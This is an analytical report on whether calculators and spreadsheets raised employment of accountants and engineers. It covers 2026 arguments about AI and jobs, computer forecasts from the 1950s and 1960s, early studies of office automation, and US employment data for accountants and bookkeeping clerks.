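# Did calculators and spreadsheets raise demand for engineers and accountants, and does that tell us anything about AI?

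## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

An electronic spreadsheet is a program that holds figures in a grid and recalculates it whenever someone changes a figure. VisiCalc, the first with the modern layout, went on sale for the Apple II computer in October 1979. Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Excel followed. Electronic calculators had reached the desks of engineers and bookkeepers some years earlier. These tools did arithmetic that people had been paid to do, but engineering and accounting survived as professions, and the number of accountants in the United States rose.

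Generative AI (models that produce text, code and other content on request) came into wide use in late 2022. Since then, people have often argued that calculators did not end engineering and the number of accountants grew after the spreadsheet arrived, so AI need not eliminate office jobs either. They are responding to some stark forecasts, several of which the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein (2026) collects in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expects AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. In a Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, 70% of Americans thought AI would mean fewer job opportunities, up from 56% a year before.

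### The spreadsheet and the accountants

The best-known form of the argument goes back to a February 2015 broadcast by Planet Money, an economics programme on the US public radio network NPR. In *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, Jacob Goldstein told the story of Allen Sneider, a Boston accountant who in the 1970s could spend a whole day re-adding columns after one small change. The spreadsheet program VisiCalc did the same work in seconds, and Sneider became its first registered owner. Goldstein reported that the software replaced many bookkeepers and accounting clerks while the number of accountants rose. He explained that once recalculating was so quick, people began asking accountants what would happen if they hired more staff, cut a price or took out a loan.

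That broadcast gave no counts. The numbers come from the Planet Money podcast, which reported that the US had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants. (An accounting clerk, or bookkeeping clerk, records transactions and keeps accounts. An accountant, usually with a degree, prepares, interprets or audits them.) The economics writer Tim Harford repeated the numbers in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, and made the same case in his Financial Times column, which Memex's *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?* excerpts. The point, he wrote, was that automation gradually takes over the routine parts of a job and leaves people to adapt to the rest, "not really whether 600,000 is more than 400,000".

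Later users of the argument have been bolder, and many of them published within a few weeks of each other in spring 2026. Eldar Maksymov (2026), in *The Jevons Paradox and Insatiable Humans*, dated 6 April, treats American accountants as the "cleanest modern test" of an idea from the economist William Stanley Jevons. Jevons observed in 1865 that as steam engines got more power out of each ton of coal, Britain burned more coal, because people found new uses for the cheaper power. Maksymov, an accounting professor at Arizona State University, thinks spreadsheets did the same for financial analysis. Klein took his argument to the New York Times on 3 May. Three days later David George (2026), in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, made a similar case for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2026) described the essay as the most expansive version yet of an argument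 the firm's founders had been making for months. On 7 May Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, published a chart of accountants' employment (Apollo, 2026) and concluded "more accountants, not fewer".

| Version | Starting point | Who became fewer | Who became more numerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet Money, as repeated at the BBC | 1980 | 400,000 fewer accounting clerks | 600,000 more accountants |
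| Klein, drawing on Maksymov | 1979 | no figure | four times as many accountants |
| George | none given | about 1 million fewer bookkeepers | about 1.5 million more financial analysts |
| Slok, at Apollo | Excel 5.0, in 1993 | no figure | accountants |

These versions describe different events. A rise of 600,000 is a quadrupling only if the starting number was 200,000, so Planet Money and Maksymov almost certainly did not count the same people. Checking either figure requires employment records. The wording is also inconsistent. Klein recalls predictions of mass unemployment for bookkeepers, then reports that "instead" the number of accountants, a different occupation, quadrupled. George writes that better computing "led to an explosion of bookkeepers" and, directly afterwards, that the country lost about a million of them.

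A broader version of the claim is about total employment rather than accountants. MIT Sloan's *AI and jobs* reported in October 2026 on a talk in which Fabien Curto Millet, Google's chief economist, called technology "routinely a net creator of jobs". He cited research by his colleague James Manyika, which found that the personal computer eliminated 3.5 million US jobs, including those of typewriter makers and clerical workers, and created 19 million. The broader claim could be true even if accounting had collapsed, so it is little help to someone deciding whether to train as an accountant. Farming, for example, fell from about 41% of the American workforce in 1900 to 2% in 2000, according to Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed*, and the displaced farm workers and their descendants found other work.

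### The calculator and the mathematicians

The calculator version of the claim is less precise and usually comes without figures. *Calculators didn't replace mathematicians, and AI won't replace humans*, a 2019 World Economic Forum article by an author from the business-software company Globality, argues that calculators and then spreadsheets only made mathematicians "more valuable". It doesn't give the number of mathematicians or their pay. "More valuable" might mean better paid, more numerous or more productive, and each reading would need its own data.

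The same author later notes that "calculator" and "computer" were once job titles, which is a problem for the argument. A human computer was someone employed to do calculations by hand or with a desk machine, and later machines took over that work. Asking how mathematicians or engineers fared covers only the people who used the results of calculation. It leaves out the people who produced those results, much as Klein's sentence leaves out the bookkeeping clerks.

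The calculator argument is sometimes about skills rather than jobs. In November 2026, a database specialist who blogs as way0utwest received an email under the line "Nobody forgot how to do maths when calculators showed up", offering an interview with someone who considered the AI panic overblown. In his reply, *Nobody Forgot Math With Calculators*, way0utwest (2026) admitted that he had not forgotten how to do maths but had got worse at it. Every autumn he struggles with sums like 16 divided by 7 when he scores volleyball players. That is a fair point about skills, but it has no bearing on how many people calculate for a living.

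In *Predicting AI job exposure*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans combines the two forms into a stronger claim. He points out that offices spent a century automating accounting with calculating machines, punch cards, mainframes, databases and spreadsheets, and the number of accountants kept rising. A century of growth is harder to dismiss as luck than a single decade of growth after VisiCalc would be.

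### What the doubters dispute

Amodei took up the Jevons argument at a press briefing in New York on 5 May 2026. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their working day and makes them roughly ten times as productive. But he added that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that a system under more strain than usual may behave in strange ways. Lichtenberg (2026), who reported the exchange in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, pointed out that new demand takes time to appear and workers take time to retrain, so total demand may grow too late to help the people the technology displaces first.

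The accounting researcher John Gallemore raised a blunter doubt about demand for accountants. The University of North Carolina's business school quoted him as saying that where he once needed "10 or 20 junior accountants", he might now need two to oversee the process (UNC Kenan-Flagler, 2026).

Gallemore and Maksymov do not quite contradict each other, because Gallemore's remark is about how many juniors a given amount of work requires, while the Jevons argument is about how much work there will be. If two juniors can do the work of ten, the amount of accounting must grow fivefold to keep the number of juniors steady; if two can do the work of twenty, it must grow tenfold. That growth depends on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price, which we can't infer from the labour saved alone.

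### Distinctions the argument depends on

A task is one piece of work within a job, and an occupation is a group of jobs that official statistics count together. *The Jevons Employment Effect From AI* (Slok, 2026) says an accountant's tasks include reconciling books, preparing workpapers, handling audits and preparing tax returns. Software that reconciles the books leaves the other three. *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Matt Robinson, Chicago Booth Review) retells the usual cautionary tale about radiology. Ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they could. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and the country is short of radiologists. Reading scans is one of a radiologist's tasks, which also include checking findings against a patient's history, judging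 urgency and signing reports.

But some jobs consist largely of one task. The US had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950, and according to Conversable Economist (2026), the job later disappeared. A study of what automation does to occupations has to include the operators as well as the accountants, because a list drawn only from occupations that still exist will always show that occupations survive.

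Statisticians also change how they define occupations over time. Evans found that "billing, posting and calculating machine operator" appeared in US census data for a decade or so and then vanished, though a person might have kept track of the same stock throughout. The label "accountant" has stayed the same while the work has changed. A count of accountants could therefore rise partly because employers gave the title to people they would once have called bookkeepers.

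Employment, the number of people working in an occupation, differs from labour demand, the number employers want to hire at a given wage. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology’s Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* reports that there were 1.6 million accountants, 340,000 fewer than five years earlier, while companies complained that they could not find enough. On that account, employment fell because too few people sought the jobs. Employment can also rise without a rise in demand, if universities produce more accounting graduates and they take jobs at lower pay. Pay helps to distinguish the cases, since more workers at higher wages suggest that demand has grown, and more workers at lower wages suggest that supply has.

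What happens to an occupation can also differ from what happens to the people in it. Planet Money's numbers don't show that any clerk became an accountant. The people who joined audit firms in 1995 may have been new graduates, not clerks who had lost their jobs in 1985. George is unusual among the optimists in addressing this question, using travel agents as his example. Payrolls at US travel agencies have roughly halved since 2000, but he argues that the agents found work elsewhere, because about the same share of Americans has a job now as then, after adjustment for ageing. Travel agents are far too few to affect that share noticeably, and it would look much the same if all those who left had retired early or taken worse jobs. George adds that average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the overall average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, but that figure covers only the people who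 stayed and could have risen simply because the lowest-paid agents left.

Finally, showing that a tool raised demand requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the tool. Maksymov states that the number of accountants quadrupled, growing at nearly seven times the rate of the population, which implies that the population grew by somewhat over 40%. An occupation that only kept pace with the population would have grown by that much even without VisiCalc. Evans names regulatory changes as another cause, because they created new accounting requirements and a surge in the hiring of certified public accountants.

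### Four claims in one

Pulled apart, the argument makes four claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others:

1. Employment in the occupation grew after the tool arrived.
2. The tool caused the growth.
3. The clerks whose tasks the tool took over did not lose by it.
4. AI will work the same way.

Employment records can show whether the occupation grew, provided the series uses one definition throughout and begins before the tool was introduced. Slok starts in 1993, which is too late because accountants had already had spreadsheets for fourteen years. The count should also include bookkeeping clerks. In Planet Money's figures, accountants and clerks together grew by 200,000 over about 35 years, which is much less striking than the gain of 600,000 for accountants alone.

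Showing that the spreadsheet caused the growth requires a comparison, for instance between firms or occupations that adopted computers early and those that adopted them late. Klein quotes one from Maksymov, who says that employment grew faster in every major occupational group that adopted computers heavily than in groups that did not. This is better evidence than a single rising trend, but employers may have bought computers for the kinds of work that were already expanding. Evidence on prices would also help, because the Jevons mechanism requires that accounting services became cheaper and that customers bought more of them as a result.

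Occupational totals don't show what happened to individual clerks. That requires records that follow the same people for years and show what they did next and what they earned. A fall of 400,000 might mean that 400,000 clerks were dismissed, or that older clerks retired and employers did not replace them, in which case the people harmed were mainly young people who never got the job. Maksymov himself, writing about AI, calls the near-term displacement "real and painful".

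Historical data alone cannot support the claim about AI. There must also be a reason to think that AI shares whatever features made employment grow in the earlier cases. Klein concedes that AI's flexibility may make it a substitute for workers where older tools were complements. Quartz explains the worry in more detail, saying that earlier machines took over bounded tasks and left judgement to people, who could move towards work that needed it. Evans uses the accountants to make a narrower point than the other optimists do. He argues that anyone who had ranked professions by their exposure to computers in the 1970s would have put accountants near the top and been wrong about their future. That is a good reason not to infer that a job will shrink from the fact that a machine can do much of it. It does not support inferring that the job will grow, and Evans does not do so.

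## What did forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s expect computers to do to office and engineering jobs?

The best-known forecasts from the early years of business computing, made between 1958 and 1967, were mostly about clerks, middle managers or workers in general. A few forecasters expected computers to take over some engineering design and much of the drafting, but none predicted the end of engineering or accounting as a profession. The forecasts therefore give little support to the belief that experts wrongly predicted the end of these professions, a belief that makes the argument from calculators and spreadsheets more persuasive.

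Forecasters were writing about rare and expensive machines. An American business first installed a computer in 1954. *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Office Workers* (Paschell and Willis, 1958) reports that the country had more than 1,000 medium and large systems by early 1958. A large one cost over a million dollars to buy, or at least $25,000 a month to rent. The main buyers were government agencies, insurers, utilities and big manufacturers, so forecasters had those offices in mind.

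### Clerks

Paschell and Willis wrote their bulletin for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to help young people choose an occupation. Clerical workers then numbered more than 9 million, about one American worker in seven, up from one in twenty in 1910. Their numbers had kept growing while offices bought typewriters, adding machines, bookkeeping machines and punched-card equipment, which sorted and totalled data recorded as holes in cards. Paschell and Willis attributed this growth to the increasing volume and complexity of paperwork. Today's optimists say much the same about spreadsheets, though the argument predates spreadsheets by at least twenty years.

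Paschell and Willis expected computers to displace many of the clerks who sorted and filed records or ran adding, billing and bookkeeping machines. Someone at one government installation had estimated that a large computer could do in about half an hour the sums that would take a person with a desk calculator a year. In big companies, machine bookkeepers had already largely replaced hand bookkeepers, and now programmers and computer operators might take over the bookkeeping. Secretaries, receptionists, complaint clerks and bill collectors seemed least at risk, because their work called for judgement or contact with people. Stenographers also looked safe, because offices kept hiring more of them despite having used dictating machines for years.

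The two expected each clerk to produce more and clerical employment to keep growing, but more slowly. They also thought the effects would stay small for several years, because a company might spend many months deciding whether to buy a computer and a long time after that training staff. It would then usually run the old clerical system alongside the new one for several months, sometimes for a year or more. Even file clerks and calculating-machine operators could expect plenty of openings into the early 1960s, partly because so many young women left office work to marry or bring up children.

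This forecast discusses accountants mainly as recruits for computer work. Much of the work being moved to computers was accounting, so employers often chose people from accounting departments to train as programmers. Paschell and Willis mentioned engineering uses of the computer but set them aside because they involved few clerks.

### Managers

The most influential forecast about managers was Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler's "Management in the 1980's" (Harvard Business Review, 1958). They expected computers and mathematical decision methods to move planning from many middle managers to specialists and top executives, just as industrial engineers had earlier taken the planning of work away from factory hands. They also expected large companies to become more centralised and many middle-management jobs to lose status and pay, although some of the more technical ones would gain.

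Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, went further in the same year. Klahr and Leavitt's *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs* quotes their claim that computers were about to reach the core of management, "the exercise of judgment and intuition". Simon and Newell based this claim on their work with heuristic programs, which look for a good answer by making sensible guesses instead of checking every possibility.

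In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985, Simon expected that well before that year machines would be technically able to replace people in any function in an organisation. He thought a company's clerical departments, including accounting, would be more automated than most factories. But he did not expect mass unemployment. Even if machines could do everything, he argued, it would pay to employ people wherever the machines' advantage was smallest, such as in work that depends on meeting others face to face. His forecast was one of the boldest about what machines would be able to do but one of the least worried about jobs, so a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" would not cover both parts.

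Leavitt and Whisler had predicted a reshuffle in which some managers would lose and others would gain, but later writers remembered a cruder forecast. The management writer Peter Drucker, in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, recalled experts saying that middle management would disappear by 1980. Some people may well have said so.

### Engineers and drafters

*What have computers to do with management?* (1959) lists routine engineering design, repetitive clerical work and calculation among the kinds of work to which automation was spreading. The paper came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. It also predicts, as many later forecasts do not, that once programmers had solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend mainly on costs and other consequences, and less on whether the computer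 could do the job.

The most specific forecast about technical staff comes from Bruce Garrett's *The Impact of ADP on the Future Managerial Environment* (1965), where ADP stands for automatic data processing. Garrett, a US Army employee at the Missile Command in Alabama, compiled other people's predictions to help managers plan for computers. He expected techniques due in 1969 and 1970 to affect professional and semi-professional jobs that automation had not yet touched, naming middle management, drafting and design.

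Drafters turned engineers' designs into detailed technical drawings. Garrett expected that by 1968 a designer would be able to alter a drawing on a screen, leave the calculations and scaling to a computer, and photograph the finished version. He expected simple systems to come into use in 1967 and 1968, and elaborate ones to become economical after 1970. He cited estimates that such a system could cut the hours a company spent on drafting by 80%. Like Gallemore's remark about junior accountants, these estimates cover only the labour needed for a given amount of work, so they are not forecasts of the number of drafters.

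Two years later, another RAND paper, L. S. Hill's *Some Implications of Automated Design on the Engineering Process* (1967), reported that computers could already design parts that engineers could define mathematically. They also let engineers test a design repeatedly and consider many more alternatives. Nobody would have done much of this testing by hand, so it didn't simply replace engineers' hours. Hill found the savings hard to prove because companies kept poor records of engineering costs, but expected competition to push automation forward anyway.

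Garrett also reproduced a prediction that by the mid-1960s, small computers renting for $150 to $350 a month would serve as far better desk calculators. They would keep the accounts of a small manufacturer, or do engineering calculations for a laboratory that could not justify a large machine. This was a good forecast of the technology, since Olivetti began selling a programmable desktop calculator, the Programma 101, in 1965. But it included no estimate of how cheap calculation would affect the number of accountants or engineers.

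There was such an estimate for computer staff. Garrett expected computers to take over routine coding and included programmers among the new occupations that would partly disappear within the decade. He reprinted figures that put the number of programmers at about 78,000 in 1964 and projected that the country would need 234,000 by 1970 with the methods of the day, or 145,000 with better programming tools. So even a forecaster who expected automation to remove more than a third of the work expected the number of programmers to nearly double, because the number of computers was rising so fast.

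### Workers in general

In March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines would create almost unlimited capacity to produce while needing less and less labour. Since most people got their income from a job, the group wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. They did not single out office work or say when the jobs would be gone.

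Trade unions shared some of the fear. Garrett reprinted a summary of labour's views that included the concern that automation might lead to "wholesale unemployment and a depression". The unions' remedies included a shorter working week, earlier retirement, retraining and more federal spending to speed up economic growth.

Congress created a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which reported in 1966. Its members included union leaders, company executives and economists, and they looked about ten years ahead. They concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work itself, and that the high unemployment of the early 1960s came from slow growth in total spending. They also recommended public employment for people who could not find other work and favoured a floor under family incomes.

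### What happened in the first offices with computers

Forecasters had some evidence to work from, because government and university researchers were already visiting offices that had installed computers. The most detailed figures come from *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960), a Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 private offices with large computers. At 18 of them, the researchers tracked the people whose units had moved work to the computer, from six months before installation to a year after it.

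| Position a year after installation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same position | 1,498 | 53.3% |
| New position in the same unit | 552 | 19.7% |
| Moved to another unit, other than computing | 279 | 9.9% |
| Moved to the computer unit | 52 | 1.9% |
| Quit | 328 | 11.7% |
| Retired, died or took leave | 77 | 2.7% |
| Dismissed for other reasons | 13 | 0.5% |
| Laid off | 9 | 0.3% |

Only nine of the 2,808 people were laid off, but this doesn't fully answer the pessimists, because employment in these units fell by about 25% over the same 18 months. Employers could cut jobs with few layoffs because a computer took nearly three years on average to plan, install and bring into normal use, and they left vacancies unfilled during that time. Resignations, retirements and transfers to other units removed about 27% of the original staff, more than enough to account for the fall. So the main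 losers were people who would otherwise have got jobs there. Several offices also cut overtime and part-time work.

Nearly a third of the employees who remained had moved to a higher grade and only 33 had dropped to a lower one, though Weinberg noted that some of the promotions would have happened anyway. Conditions were also favourable, because these were large offices in prosperous years, with plenty of other clerical jobs to move people into. At the end of 1958, after the study's count had ended, managers at one company where business had contracted laid off staff whose work had gone onto the computer.

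From December 1953 to December 1957, total office employment rose by 7% at the 17 offices in the study that had figures, while the number of clerical workers nationally rose by about 15%. Weinberg read this as a sign that computers were slowing the growth of office jobs. The evidence for that is weak, because the units that gave work to the computer held on average only about 5% of an office's employees, so a 25% cut in them would lower the total by little more than 1%. Most of the gap must have come from something else, such as how fast these companies were growing or a wider restraint on hiring. Employment changes also varied widely across the offices, with six growing by 15% or more and four shrinking.

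These records are more useful for this report's question than most of the forecasts because accountants can be identified in them. The affected units had 157 accounting and other professional employees. A year after the computer arrived, 81.5% were still doing that kind of work and 8.3% (13 people) had moved into computing. Only 5.7% had left the company, compared with 15% of all staff in those units.

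Accountants also benefited from the jobs the computer created. The 20 offices employed 915 people to plan, program, run and manage their systems, and these jobs were at the top of the office pay scale. Garrett reprinted a breakdown from the same study, in which 35.5% of the 915 had come from accounting and professional jobs and 10.7% from posting, checking and filing. The typical recruit for programming was a man aged 25 to 34 with some college education. Few of the new jobs went to the clerks who needed one, since only 52 of the 915 people came from the units that had lost work to the computer.

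The federal government had much the same experience. Ten agencies that had installed many computers over three years reported 1,628 cases in which eliminating a position led to a reassignment, a refused reassignment or a departure, according to figures in Garrett. Only about 33, or 2%, were layoffs. Growing programmes, at least two years' notice of each change and normal turnover did much to limit layoffs.

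*The Impact of EDP on Management Organization and Managerial Work* (Charles Myers, Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 1965) gave early results from ten large life insurance companies. (EDP, or electronic data processing, meant office computing.) The amount of life insurance in force in the United States had grown more than fivefold since 1945. Yet administrative employment at the companies' home offices had grown only slowly in the previous ten years, and the number of low-level clerks generally fell after a new system was installed. Turnover again solved most of the problem of surplus clerks, but it did not help some older male clerks, whose long service had brought them salaries that no other clerical job would match.

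One insurer was an exception. After setting up an integrated computer system, it brought in management consultants to reorganise the work, and it then needed strikingly fewer staff. The MIT researchers suspected that fear of disruption was slowing other companies down, and that the potential for displacement was great. If so, job losses might only have been delayed, and a count of nine layoffs in the first year after a computer was installed cannot rule that out.

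At the insurers that had figures, the number of middle managers had risen "rather sharply", despite what Myers called their "predicted demise". Not all of the increase was due to the computer. Some companies had appointed a second manager beside one who could not adapt to the new system, others were training replacements for a wave of retirements, and insurance contracts had become more complicated.

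Another MIT case fits Leavitt and Whisler's forecast better. In 1960 a maker of consumer durables began to control the stock of its 25 parts depots by computer from the home office, and it later centralised their accounting too. Depot staff fell by 460 and home office staff rose by 210, a net loss of 250 jobs. The depots lost 25 supervisors' posts, while the home office gained three. Myers also cited the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse, which had abolished its entire regional accounting organisation within three years. But when an MIT student interviewed officials at eight companies with computers, he found no clear trend towards centralised decisions. In banking, some investment decisions no longer went to a senior official for review, because junior staff could get the analysis from the computer.

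### How the forecasts turned out

A forecaster can be right about what a machine will do but wrong about when it will do it and how it will affect jobs, so judging these three predictions separately is fairer.

| Forecast | Technical capability | Timing | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paschell and Willis, 1958 | Right about payroll, billing and bookkeeping | Right that early effects would be small | Right about programmers; wrong that clerical growth would slow in the 1960s |
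| Leavitt and Whisler, 1958 | Too hopeful about company-wide systems | Little sign of it by the mid-1960s | Middle managers became more numerous for at least two decades |
| RAND paper, 1959 | Right about routine design | No date | No forecast |
| Simon, 1960 | Wrong for 1985 | Far too early | Right that people would still have jobs |
| "Triple Revolution", 1964 | Exaggerated | No date, but treated as urgent | Wrong for the decades that followed |
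| Garrett on drafting, 1965 | Right | About ten years too early | Hours per drawing only, no headcount |
| National Commission, 1966 | Cautious, and broadly right | Looked about ten years ahead | Right that employment would keep growing |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics was most accurate about what computers would be able to do. By April 1965, in a survey of large corporations that Myers cited, 99% of the companies that listed their uses of computers named accounting, and 47% named scientific and engineering work. The Bureau's forecasters were also right that the first years would bring few dismissals. Their main error was about the total number of clerical workers. The country had about 9.6 million in February 1960 and nearly 14 million by 1970, according to the government's household survey, a faster rise than in the 1950s. The total grew even though computers reduced the labour needed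 for many clerical tasks, as the studies of individual offices found.

A later review, Economist Writing Every Day's *Automation report from 1958*, praises the bulletin for seeing that data processing would create new jobs. It faults the bulletin for failing to foresee personal computers and the internet, and so expecting jobs such as secretary and stenographer to keep growing. That counts as a mistake in careers advice, even though personal computers did not reach most offices until the 1980s. A school-leaver who trained as a secretary on the bulletin's advice in 1958 would have been in her forties by then, with about twenty years of work ahead of her.

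Forecasts about managers failed partly because the technology they depended on did not work. Leavitt and Whisler's forecast assumed that information would flow easily to the top. Many companies hoped to achieve this with "totally integrated" systems that would tie all their departments together, but the historian Thomas Haigh found that such systems proved impossible to build and that some companies were publicly retreating from them by the end of the 1960s. In about 1966, Klahr and Leavitt wrote that computers had affected many routine jobs at lower levels, but that middle managers "have not been swept away" and heuristic programs had hardly left the universities. They reasonably added that the forecast was for the 1980s, which were still many years away.

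Drucker thought few predictions had failed as fast or as completely as the one that middle management would disappear. By his account, a boom in middle management began while forecasters were still predicting its end, and it lasted twenty years. In *Slimming Management's Midriff*, a later essay, he estimated that in many companies the layers between first-line supervisors and the top had grown three or four times as fast as sales. Companies whose management grew that much faster than their business may have been wasting money on it, and many large American companies did cut middle management in the 1980s, the decade Leavitt and Whisler had named in their forecast.

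The National Commission's view of overall employment held up much better than that of the "Triple Revolution". Unemployment fell below 4% in 1966, when more computers were in use than ever. The computer drafting method Garrett described did arrive, but later than he expected, becoming common only in the 1980s. The effect he predicted on employment had to wait until the equipment became cheap. The RAND paper had implied something close to this in 1959 by treating economics as the deciding factor.

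The 1950s and 1960s offer no failed forecast that computers would eliminate accountants. The explicit warning came in 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put the probability that computers could take over the work of accountants and auditors at 94%, perhaps within a decade or two. The early record also supports Evans's longer view of the spreadsheet's history, because large companies had been putting their accounts on computers for about 25 years when VisiCalc arrived.

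## What happened to bookkeepers and accountants after the spreadsheet?

In the thirty years after VisiCalc went on sale, the number of American accountants rose by about 600,000 and the number of bookkeeping clerks fell by about as many, so the popular story is right about the direction of both changes. But the number of accountants had been growing faster in the 1970s, before anyone could buy a spreadsheet program, and the number of clerks fell most after 2000, when spreadsheets were already twenty years old.

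### What the spreadsheet automated

A spreadsheet used to be a large sheet of ruled paper, or several sheets taped together (Alabama Public Radio, 2015). Suppose a small bakery plans its first quarter on one. The owner expects to sell $10,000 of bread in January and 10% more each month after that. Ingredients cost 40% of sales, wages and rent come to $5,000 a month, and the bakery starts the year with $2,000 in the bank. The owner then lowers the January sales forecast to $9,000.

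| Dollars | January | February | March | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10,000 → 9,000 | 11,000 → 9,900 | 12,100 → 10,890 | 33,100 → 29,790 |
| Ingredients | 4,000 → 3,600 | 4,400 → 3,960 | 4,840 → 4,356 | 13,240 → 11,916 |
| Wages and rent | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Profit | 1,000 → 400 | 1,600 → 940 | 2,260 → 1,534 | 4,860 → 2,874 |
| Cash at month's end | 3,000 → 2,400 | 4,600 → 3,340 | 6,860 → 4,874 | |

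When the owner changed one figure, fourteen others had to change too. On paper, someone had to erase and recalculate each one, then add the columns and rows again to check that they agreed. An error in February's profit would carry through to March's cash. A company budget with twelve months and sixty lines has hundreds of such figures, so a single revision could take Allen Sneider, the Boston accountant in Goldstein's broadcast, a whole day.

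In a spreadsheet program, those fourteen cells hold formulas. The formula for February's sales is "January's sales times 1.1", so the program can recalculate the whole page when the owner types 9,000. The owner can then see that a 10% fall in sales cuts the quarter's profit by 41%, because wages and rent stay the same.

Dan Bricklin thought of VisiCalc as a student at Harvard Business School, while watching a professor do this kind of arithmetic on a blackboard, and wrote it with Bob Frankston, a friend from MIT. Lotus 1-2-3 followed for the IBM PC in January 1983 and added charts and a simple database. According to a history of accounting software by the blogger Jannes Klaas, it had sales of $53 million in its first year at $495 a copy. That implies a little over 100,000 copies, or more if dealers paid less, in a country with 1.1 million accountants.

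So most accountants did not have a spreadsheet program in 1980, the year Planet Money counts from. Lacher (1997) says in *The Power of Spreadsheets* that accountants could throw away their paper pads only once Lotus 1-2-3 arrived. Many may have switched even later. Klaas quotes Roman Kepczyk, who joined an accounting firm in Arizona in January 1986 and found that most accountants still worked on multi-column pads and totalled the figures on adding machines. *A Journal Survey* (1997), in Journal of Accountancy, went to more than 4,000 members of the American Institute of CPAs. By then, 98% of those who replied used a spreadsheet regularly, for an average of 11.7 hours a week. Any large effect on employment should therefore appear from the mid-1980s on.

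### Who kept the ledgers

The bakery's budget is a plan, and accountants, analysts and managers mostly drew up such plans. Bookkeeping clerks spent much more of their time recording past transactions. When a shop sells goods on credit, a clerk writes an invoice, enters it in the sales ledger, adds it to what the customer owes, and later records the payment. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction goes into two accounts, so that the books balance if the clerk has made no mistake. A spreadsheet can hold such records, but it was a poor tool for keeping them, and other software handled most of the record-keeping.

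Large companies put this recording on mainframe computers decades before VisiCalc, though not always smoothly. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen told General Electric that a computer could run the payroll for 10,000 workers at its Louisville appliance plant in two hours. Klaas reports that the first attempt had not finished after 40 hours, and that the system worked properly only in late 1956.

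Small firms couldn't automate their bookkeeping until there were packaged accounting programs that ran on cheap computers. Peachtree, founded in Atlanta in 1978, was an early seller, and its dealers had to explain to customers what a debit was. QuickBooks came out in 1991, and its maker advertised it as accounting software "with no accounting in it". Someone enters an invoice once, and the program updates the customer's balance, the sales total and the general ledger, automating the posting that clerks had done by hand.

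Accountants treated these programs as different tools. The 1997 survey had separate questions about spreadsheets, general accounting packages and programs for "client write-up", which means compiling a client's books from its records. Nearly all the accountants used a spreadsheet, but only 40% did client write-up on a computer.

The BBC article says that VisiCalc and Excel "put hundreds of thousands of accounting clerks out of work", but mainframes and ledger packages did that. The mistake matters for the larger argument because, broadly, one family of programs took over the clerks' recording and another made planning easier for accountants, rather than a single tool destroying one job and creating a better one, as the usual story has it.

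### The employment record

The best long series combine the census, which records people's occupations every ten years, with a monthly survey of a sample of households that the government has run since the 1940s. For accountants up to 1970, the table uses the Census Bureau's historical series, which counts both people who had work and people looking for it. *Occupational winners and losers* (Leon 1982) gives the household survey's averages for 1972 and 1980. The later rows come from the same survey, rounded more heavily for 2022.

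| Year | Source | Accountants and auditors (millions) | Share of all workers | Bookkeeping clerks (millions) | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Census | 0.39 | 0.65% | 0.74 | 1.30% |
| 1960 | Census | 0.50 | 0.73% | 0.97 | 1.51% |
| 1970 | Census | 0.71 | 0.89% | 1.63 | 2.13% |
| 1972 | Household survey | 0.71 | 0.87% | 1.58 | 1.94% |
| 1980 | Household survey | 1.05 | 1.08% | 1.90 | 1.96% |
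| | *New classification in 1983* | | | | |
| 1983 | Household survey | 1.11 | 1.10% | 1.97 | 1.95% |
| 2000 | Household survey | 1.59 | 1.18% | 1.72 | 1.27% |
| | *New classification in 2003* | | | | |
| 2010 | Household survey | 1.65 | 1.18% | 1.30 | 0.93% |
| | *Smaller revisions in 2011 and 2020* | | | | |
| 2022 | Household survey | about 1.6 | about 1.0% | about 1 | 0.6% to 0.7% |

The 1983 break in the data is the most awkward because it coincides with the arrival of the spreadsheet. That year, the household survey adopted the categories of the 1980 census, which had rearranged office jobs extensively, moving 1.65 million cashiers from the clerical category to sales. "Bookkeepers" became "bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks", which may have included people the old category left out. This change alone could explain the small rise in the number of clerks between 1980 and 1983.

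Counts of the same occupation in the same year can differ by 100,000 or 200,000 depending on the source, so a gap of that size between two sources may not reflect a real change in employment. For 1980, the census gives 1.80 million bookkeepers and the household survey 1.90 million. For 2000, a version of the census recoded to the occupations of 1950 gives 1.80 million accountants, about 200,000 more than the household survey. Changing the categories also changes the count. The country had 477,000 accountants in 1960 under that year's categories and 496,000 under those of 1970.

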